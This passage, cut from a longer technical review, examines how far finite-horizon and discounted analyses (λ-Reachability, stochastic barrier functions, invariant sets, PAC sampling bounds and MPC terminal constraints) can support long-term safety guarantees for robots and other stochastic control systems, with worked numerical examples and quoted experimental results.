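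Under the strict inequality, a small approximation error can misclassify a state. A state 500 steps from failure has the value −0.0066, which an error of 0.01 could make positive. An equally small error in the other direction could make a safe state look unsafe. If the verifier allows for the error by rejecting only states with values below −0.01, it accepts states that are certain to fail 459 or more steps later, so in practice its horizon is limited again.

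Checking how well a learned function satisfies the equation doesn't easily show whether its sign is correct either. Akametalu and colleagues quote a standard result that if one more exact update changes a candidate solution by at most e, the candidate is within e/(1−γ) of the true solution. To guarantee the correct sign for a failure 500 steps away at γ = 0.99, e must be below 0.000066 in every state, including unsampled ones.

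El-Hajj and colleagues tested their equation on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The boundary of the learned safe set closely matched the one from an undiscounted solver. But the test involves only imminent failures. With the listed speed of 1 metre per second, a maximum turning rate of 1 radian per second and an obstacle radius of half a metre, any collision the car can't avoid happens within about a second. At their discount rate of 1 per second, the weight after a second is still 0.37. They also note that nobody has proved the neural-network training converges for this equation.

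The theory covers deterministic systems. For a random system, if the equation uses the expected next value and the margin is again 1 or −1, the solution is −R_γ. This is negative exactly when R∞ is positive, which matches the earlier observation that only a zero budget rules out late failures.

A small error in the model can change the value's sign even when the value itself hardly changes. If the one-state model has p = 0 and the true p is one in a million, the modelled value is 0 and the true value is −0.0001. Any discounting method that keeps the safe set exact has this problem, because restoring the missed transition changes the safe set itself.

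### Looking many steps ahead at once

A learning program also has to discover distant failures in its data. With a one-step equation, each update carries information about a failure back only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses updates of random length to speed this up.

Each update takes the lowest margin over n recorded steps, where n is random and averages 1/(1−λ). With probability δ^n, it also includes in that minimum the network's current estimate for the state after those steps. With λ = 0, every update covers one step, and the average update follows the discounted safety equation with γ = δ.

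The contraction factor is (1−λ)δ/(1−λδ). With both parameters at 0.99, it is 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ goes to 1, even if δ stays fixed. So λ can approach 1 for an accurate value while δ stays below 1 for a contraction, whereas in the discounted safety equation γ has to meet both requirements.

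For any fixed λ below 1, the value can still be too high. With both parameters at 0.99, the trajectory used earlier has the value

1 − 2 × 0.99^k × (1 + 0.01k).

This is positive when an inevitable failure is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 for the discounted safety equation. Raising λ to 0.999 while leaving δ at 0.99 increases the threshold to about 800 steps. λ-Reachability therefore reduces the bias, but the bias disappears only in the limit.

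Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, in simulation and then on the real machine. They pushed the real robot to make it lose its balance and threw balls at it to test collision avoidance. The baseline was the discounted safety equation with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. For each method, the table gives the average share of the possible warning time before a failure that the method achieved, and the share of states leading to failure that the method classified as safe.

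| Task | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, baseline | Missed danger, λ-Reachability | Missed danger, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 98% | 22% | 6% | 60% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 99% | 23% | 6% | 60% |
| Real robot, balance | 81% | 62% | 20% | 45% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 74% | 14% | 31% | 72% |

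The improvement in simulation is large, but it probably reflects faster learning more than a smaller bias at convergence. Setting λ to 0 gave a warning time of 26% on flat ground, close to the baseline's 22%, and training lasted only 2,000 updates. The comparison on the real robot is less even because λ-Reachability had additional training objectives there that the baseline lacked, including one for the sign of the value. A shorter look-ahead did slightly better in the real balance test, with a warning time of 84% at λ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict.

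Two training choices favour classifying states as safe. The network starts by giving every state a safe value, because an initial false alarm could sustain itself like the parked robot's −1. The method also trains two networks and uses the safer of their estimates in each update. Both choices help prevent false alarms, but a dangerous state unlike any in the training data may keep its initial safe value.

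The test results also depend on how Chen and colleagues decided which states were safe. If a recorded run ended without a failure, they assumed that the robot would stay safe forever. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false and can bias the results. The simulated runs lasted 1,000 steps. A robot with a failure probability of 0.00001 per step would complete 99% of such runs without failing, but at 50 decisions a second it would have an 83% chance of failing within an hour. The missed-danger rates therefore measure how well the method predicts failures within a run, not after it.

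Each update was similarly limited to 200 recorded steps. A more distant failure could affect the value only through the network's own estimates. Chen and colleagues list the bias from this cut-off as a question for future work.

### Fixing the horizon instead

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) removes the discount and fixes the number of steps. The undiscounted equation then has only one solution, even without a contraction, because the value at the last step is g and each earlier value is determined by the one after it.

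The method divides the horizon into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. An error in one window passes to all the earlier ones, so the method corrects each network against simulated runs before training the next, giving extra weight to states that the network classifies as safe but from which simulated runs fail. It was applied to problems with up to 80 state variables and used to keep a small racing car from colliding.

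Apart from approximation error, the sign of V now correctly shows whether the controller can prevent a failure up to the last step. As with R_T, a failure one step later does not affect the result.

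## When can a bounded analysis support an unbounded guarantee?

A calculation over finitely many steps can support a claim about all time if it shows that the system reaches an invariant set before it fails. The system never leaves that set, so later steps need no calculation. But the claim also requires a complete list of possible disturbances, because an omitted one could push the system out of the set.

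### What a finite horizon leaves out

Laurenti and Lahijanian justify their finite horizon with the dichotomy described earlier. If the safe region contains an invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching that set without failing first. Otherwise, it is 0. A finite horizon therefore seems to lose nothing, since the infinite-horizon question either reduces to reaching a set or already has an answer.

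However, a certificate for H steps doesn't show which case applies. Suppose two controllers start at 0, face the same noise, with standard deviation 0.08 and magnitude never above 0.48, and fail if the deviation exceeds 1. The earlier controller halves the deviation at each step, and the other leaves it unchanged. Both have a ten-step failure probability below 0.0001, but the first never fails and the second is certain to fail eventually. Bounded noise therefore can't guarantee lasting safety without something to pull the system back.

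The verifier can bound the probability of staying safe forever by calculating two probabilities over the same K steps. The lower bound is the probability that the system reaches the invariant set without failing, and the upper bound is the probability that it does not fail. The earlier system, which fails with probability 0.001 per step and shuts down safely with probability 0.01, has a 0.9055 chance of shutting down safely within 500 steps and a 0.9095 chance of not failing in that time. If shutdown is permanent, these bounds determine the infinite-horizon probability, 0.9091, to within 0.004.

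The claim that the probability is otherwise 0 also requires a bounded safe region. Suppose a financial reserve grows by 1 per step on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and failure means falling below zero. No set of safe reserve levels is invariant, because any step could bring a loss large enough to cause failure. But the average growth tends to outpace the accumulated noise, and from a starting value of 10 the probability of ever failing is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion.

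### Stochastic barrier functions

The earlier barrier bound on the failure probability, b + cH, shows how quickly a finite-horizon guarantee weakens. Laurenti and Lahijanian write η for b, the highest value of the barrier function B in the starting set, and β for c, the most that its expected value can rise in one safe step. In their notation, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least

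1 − (η + βH).

The proof works backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the failure probability is at most B, because B is at least 1 in failed states and never negative elsewhere. Suppose the failure probability is at most B + kβ everywhere with k steps left. With k+1 steps left, the failure probability of a safe state is the average of the failure probabilities of its next states. That average is at most the expected next value of B plus kβ, and so at most B + (k+1)β. Repeating this H times gives the bound.

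Laurenti and Lahijanian illustrate it with the earlier random walk, which starts between −0.25 and 0.25, moves by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The simplest barrier is the indicator function, which is 1 in failed states and 0 elsewhere. Its η is 0, but a walk at the edge has an even chance of leaving, so β is about 0.5 and the resulting bound on safety is 0.

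The function B(x) = x² does much better. Adding the noise raises the expected value of x² by 0.01 at every position, so β is 0.01 and η is 0.25² = 0.0625. The table compares this hand calculation with the values that Laurenti and Lahijanian report.

| Method | Guaranteed probability of staying safe for 10 steps |
|---|---|
| Indicator function | 0 |
| Neural-network barrier | 0.802 |
| Optimized polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
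| B(x) = x² | 0.8375 |
| Optimized polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Grid with cells 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The reported figure for an optimized polynomial of degree 2 is only 0.001. Since x² also has degree 2, the low figure probably comes from the numerical search rather than the degree. The grid gets closer to the true value because it calculates the risk separately for each cell, whereas β is a single worst-case value for the whole safe region.

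If β is positive, the bound becomes useless once H reaches (1−η)/β. For x² this happens at 94 steps, when the true failure probability is about 0.58. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* that barriers of this type usually bound the probability of safety only from below. So a bound of 0 is not evidence that a system will fail.

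A good barrier can keep the bound on failure probability small over a very long horizon, even when failure is eventually certain. For the controller that halves the deviation, with full Gaussian noise, the function e^(39(x²−1)) has a β of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. It bounds the failure probability below 0.00001 over a trillion steps, although R∞ is 1. In a case like this, Laurenti and Lahijanian are right that using a finite horizon loses nothing of practical value.

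### Barriers that hold for all time

If β is 0, the bound no longer depends on H, so R∞ is at most η. For the system that can shut down, B could be 0.1 while the system is working, 0 after shutdown and 1 after failure. From the working state, the expected next value is 0.001 + 0.989 × 0.1 = 0.0999. This is no higher than 0.1, so the system has at most a 10% chance of ever failing, compared with a true chance of 9.1%.

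A bounded analysis can support an unbounded guarantee even if the system never enters an invariant set. Suppose the failure probability is 0.01 at the first step and halves after every step the system survives, as might happen if engineers keep improving a product. Every step carries some risk, but a barrier equal to twice the current failure probability never rises on average, so the probability of ever failing is at most 0.02. A method that requires the system to enter an invariant set would give no guarantee in this case.

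Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, consider the condition β = 0 often too restrictive. They cite a result that no such function exists on a bounded set where the noise never vanishes. This fits the Gaussian case: failure is certain, so η would have to be at least 1. They work in continuous time and allow β to be positive, but also use the tendency of some systems to return towards safety. If this tendency is strong enough, the failure probability over time T is at most

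1 − (1−B(x₀))e^(−βT),

where x₀ is the starting state. This bound stays below 1 for any finite T, but it still approaches 1 as T grows.

### How model error enlarges β

Suppose a verifier calculates β from a model with error ε. Capping B at 1 does not invalidate the certificate, so we can assume that B lies between 0 and 1. Moving a share ε of the probability from one set of next states to another then changes the expected value of B by at most ε. The true β is therefore at most the modelled β plus ε, and

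R_H ≤ η + (β+ε)H.

The same extra εH appears in the coupling bound for a fixed horizon. Even if the modelled β is 0, this term turns a guarantee for all time into one for a limited time. With η = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the failure probability is 0.02 after 10,000 steps and reaches 1 after 990,000. Tkachev and Abate, in *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012), similarly warn that a bound on the one-step error does not generally extend to an infinite horizon.

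A barrier can tolerate some model error if its expected value falls. Raising B in the working state from 0.1 to 0.2 weakens the guarantee to R∞ ≤ 0.2, but the expected next value is then 0.1988, a drop of 0.0012. The guarantee still holds for all time if the model error in the working state is no larger than that drop.

No barrier can leave this kind of margin in every state. In a finite model, B has a lowest value, and from a state with that value, the expected value of B cannot fall. If β is 0, it cannot rise either, so every next state in the model must also have the lowest value. The lowest-value states therefore form an invariant set. In the example, this set consists of the shutdown state, and a missed transition that restarts the machine would invalidate the certificate. So a verifier who wants a guarantee for all time should check most carefully for missed transitions out of the invariant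 set.

### Reaching an invariant set, with data

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses the dichotomy in a method that does not require knowing how likely each disturbance is. The engineer must know the continuous formula that determines the next state from the current state and a disturbance, and the closed and bounded set D of possible disturbances. The method also assumes that disturbances are independent from step to step and that every part of D has a positive probability.

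Their first theorem is the earlier equivalence between having an invariant set in the safe region and having a starting state with a positive probability of staying safe forever. Any state in an invariant set has probability 1. For the other direction, suppose V, the probability of staying safe forever, is positive somewhere, and consider the states where V is highest. V at such a state is the average of V over its next states, with failed states counting as 0. No next state can have a higher value, so almost all of them must have the same value. The system therefore stays among the highest-valued states with probability 1.

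No disturbance in D can push the system out of this set. If one could, so could all sufficiently similar disturbances, because the set is closed and the formula is continuous. Together, these disturbances would have a positive probability, which contradicts the previous step.

Tkachev and Abate had proved the case where the system stays in the set with probability 1. For systems with a choice of actions, *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) similarly concludes that the system can stay in a set with positive probability only if the set contains an "attractor".

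Wu and colleagues then divide certification into two tasks. One is to find an invariant set S. To do this, they look for a function that is negative outside the safe region and that, once nonnegative, stays nonnegative under every disturbance in D. S is the set of states where this function is nonnegative. This calculation uses D but no probabilities.

The other task is to show that the system reaches S safely. They look for a function h that is at most 0 outside the safe region and grows by at least a fixed factor r > 1 at every step before the system reaches S. Since h cannot exceed some maximum h_max outside S, this growth has to end. Starting from a state where h is at least h₀, the system must reach S within

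K = ⌊ln(h_max/h₀) / ln r⌋ + 1

steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With r = 1.1 and a starting value one quarter of the maximum, K is 15.

Requiring h to grow under every disturbance in D is often too strict, so they require it only for M sampled disturbances. Suppose h is a polynomial with m adjustable coefficients, and let κ be the acceptable probability that a new disturbance breaks the growth condition. They need

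M ≥ (2/κ)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples, with one more added to m in their implementation. The theorem then says that, with confidence at least 1−δ, every state the procedure certifies outside S has a probability of at least (1−κ)^K of staying safe forever. Only the K steps before the system reaches S count against the guarantee.

### What the experiments certify

Their first example is a point in a disc of radius 1. At each step, its distance from the centre roughly halves, but a random disturbance between −1 and 1 can counteract this, especially far from the centre. Under the strongest disturbance, the distance grows whenever its square exceeds 0.1, so the largest invariant set is an inner disc with 10% of the area. Requiring h to grow under every disturbance certifies no point outside this inner disc.

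A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients, and with δ = 0.001 and κ = 0.03 the implementation needs 1,528 sampled disturbances. One three-minute run certified 87% of the disc. The guaranteed probability is 0.97^K, which is 0.97 for states with K = 1, 0.86 for K = 5 and 0.63 for K = 15. From the point (0.45, 0), the guarantee is 0.97² = 0.94 for all time. An earlier finite-horizon method by some of the same researchers guarantees a probability of only 0.97^T over T steps, or 0.05 over 100 steps.

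The table gives the share of the safe region that each guarantee covers in four of the nine test systems, averaged over three runs.

| System | Invariant set, never fails | Safe forever with probability at least 0.8 | At least 0.5 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a disc | 10.0% | 42.8% | 74.2% | 1,528 |
| Two interacting species | 66.9% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 2,394 |
| Jet engine | 65.0% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 1,528 |
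| Six-dimensional system | 6.5% | 19.1% | 72.5% | 2,394 |

The invariant set doesn't have to be the largest one. In the two-species example, replacing an invariant set that covers 66% of the region with one that covers 12% reduced the total certified share only from 94% to 89%.

These guarantees can be far below the true probabilities. In the disc example, the disturbances cluster tightly around 0, and even from the edge of the disc the chance of failing at the next step is about one in ten million. 1,528 samples are too few to establish such a small risk from data alone. Raising the guarantee for K = 15 from 0.63 to 0.99 would require κ to fall to 0.00067, which would take about 68,000 samples. The procedure would also have to find an h that satisfies all the additional constraints.

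The number of samples doesn't depend on how long the system will stay in service. The earlier requirement of 3T/α clean observations to rule out a missed transition over T steps doesn't apply here, because Wu and colleagues assume that D is complete.

### Which errors the guarantee can withstand

Errors in the probabilities do not matter inside the invariant set. Wu and colleagues tried four disturbance distributions with the same D in the two-species example and got the same invariant set each time. If the distribution changes after certification but stays within D, a system already in S remains safe, but one still on its way to S has no such guarantee because the samples came from the old distribution.

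S can also tolerate errors of limited size if the engineer includes them in D. The controller that halves the deviation stays within 1 as long as the disturbance never exceeds 0.5. If the noise has a hard limit of 0.48, the controller will stay within 1 forever even with an additional unmodelled push of up to 0.02 at every step.

A rare disturbance outside D is more dangerous. Seven of the nine test systems use a normal or Student's t-distribution with its tails cut off, and the cut-off determines D. In the two-species example, the t-distribution has a scale of 0.03 and ends at ±0.5. If the real disturbance followed the full distribution, it would fall outside this range about once in 70,000 steps. A sample of 2,394 disturbances would have a 97% chance of containing no such value, so the engineer would probably see nothing wrong.

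If each disturbance falls outside D with probability at most ε, then all T of them stay inside with probability at least (1−ε)^T. The system therefore stays safe for T steps with probability at least

(1−κ)^K · (1−ε)^T,

which is at least (1−κ)^K − Tε. For a rate of one in 70,000, the second factor is 0.87 over 10,000 steps and 0.24 over 100,000. This is the worst case, since a disturbance outside D doesn't always cause a failure, and a system near the middle of S may withstand it easily.

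An invariant set can therefore replace many estimated probabilities with a single claim about which disturbances are possible. This helps if physics or design limits the disturbance, as when a motor has a maximum torque. If the limit is only the largest value in a data set, the verifier still has to bound the probability of exceeding it, which takes as much data as before.

### Ending every plan in an invariant set

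Control engineers use invariant sets to prevent the earlier problem of a car that looks safe until the end of its horizon but can no longer stop. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first and then plans again. A terminal constraint requires every plan to end in an invariant set, where some available action can always keep the system safe.

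If the model is exact, finding one such plan guarantees that there will always be another, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. After carrying out the first step, the controller can keep the rest of the old plan and add an action that keeps the system in the terminal set. The new plan has the same length and satisfies the same constraints. Repeating this argument at every step shows that the system stays safe forever.

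For the car, the terminal set could be all states in which it is stationary and clear of the wall. With a four-step horizon, the controller can keep driving only while it still has room to brake. With a two-step horizon, no plan can end with the car stationary, because stopping takes three steps. The controller therefore finds no valid plan while the car is still five steps from the wall, instead of approving a drive that ends in a crash.

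With this constraint, a longer horizon gives the controller more freedom but isn't necessary for safety. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the terminal set can be small and simple, because planning extends safety to every state from which the system can reach the set within the horizon. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate the largest possible set, so the constraint restricts the controller as little as possible.

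*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes finding a truly invariant set as extremely challenging for nonlinear systems. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that a numerical approximation is generally not invariant, so the controller may find a plan at one step and none at the next. Engineers often respond by allowing plans to miss the terminal set at a high penalty. The controller can then still produce a plan, but the guarantee no longer holds.

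Uncertainty makes the requirement stricter, because the system must be able to stay in the terminal set under every disturbance in the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) proves that a controller with a learned neural-network model can always find another plan, but the proof assumes that such a set exists and that the model's predicted uncertainty stays below a limit. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise cautions that a safety filter's guarantee holds only within the limits of its model, uncertainty assumptions and safe set.

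A robot in unfamiliar surroundings may not be able to meet this requirement. Even a stationary robot is not in an invariant set if an undetected vehicle can drive into it. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) presents a safety filter for robots that know only what their sensors currently detect, and argues that certifying safety for all time would require strong assumptions about the future environment. The filter therefore guarantees safety only over a finite horizon, a choice the paper compares to dropping the terminal constraint.

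An invariant set also simplifies the earlier rule for successive missions. If every mission starts in the set, the modelled probabilities of failing and of ending outside the set are both 0 for any number of missions. The bound for K missions of T steps is then just the model error, KTε.
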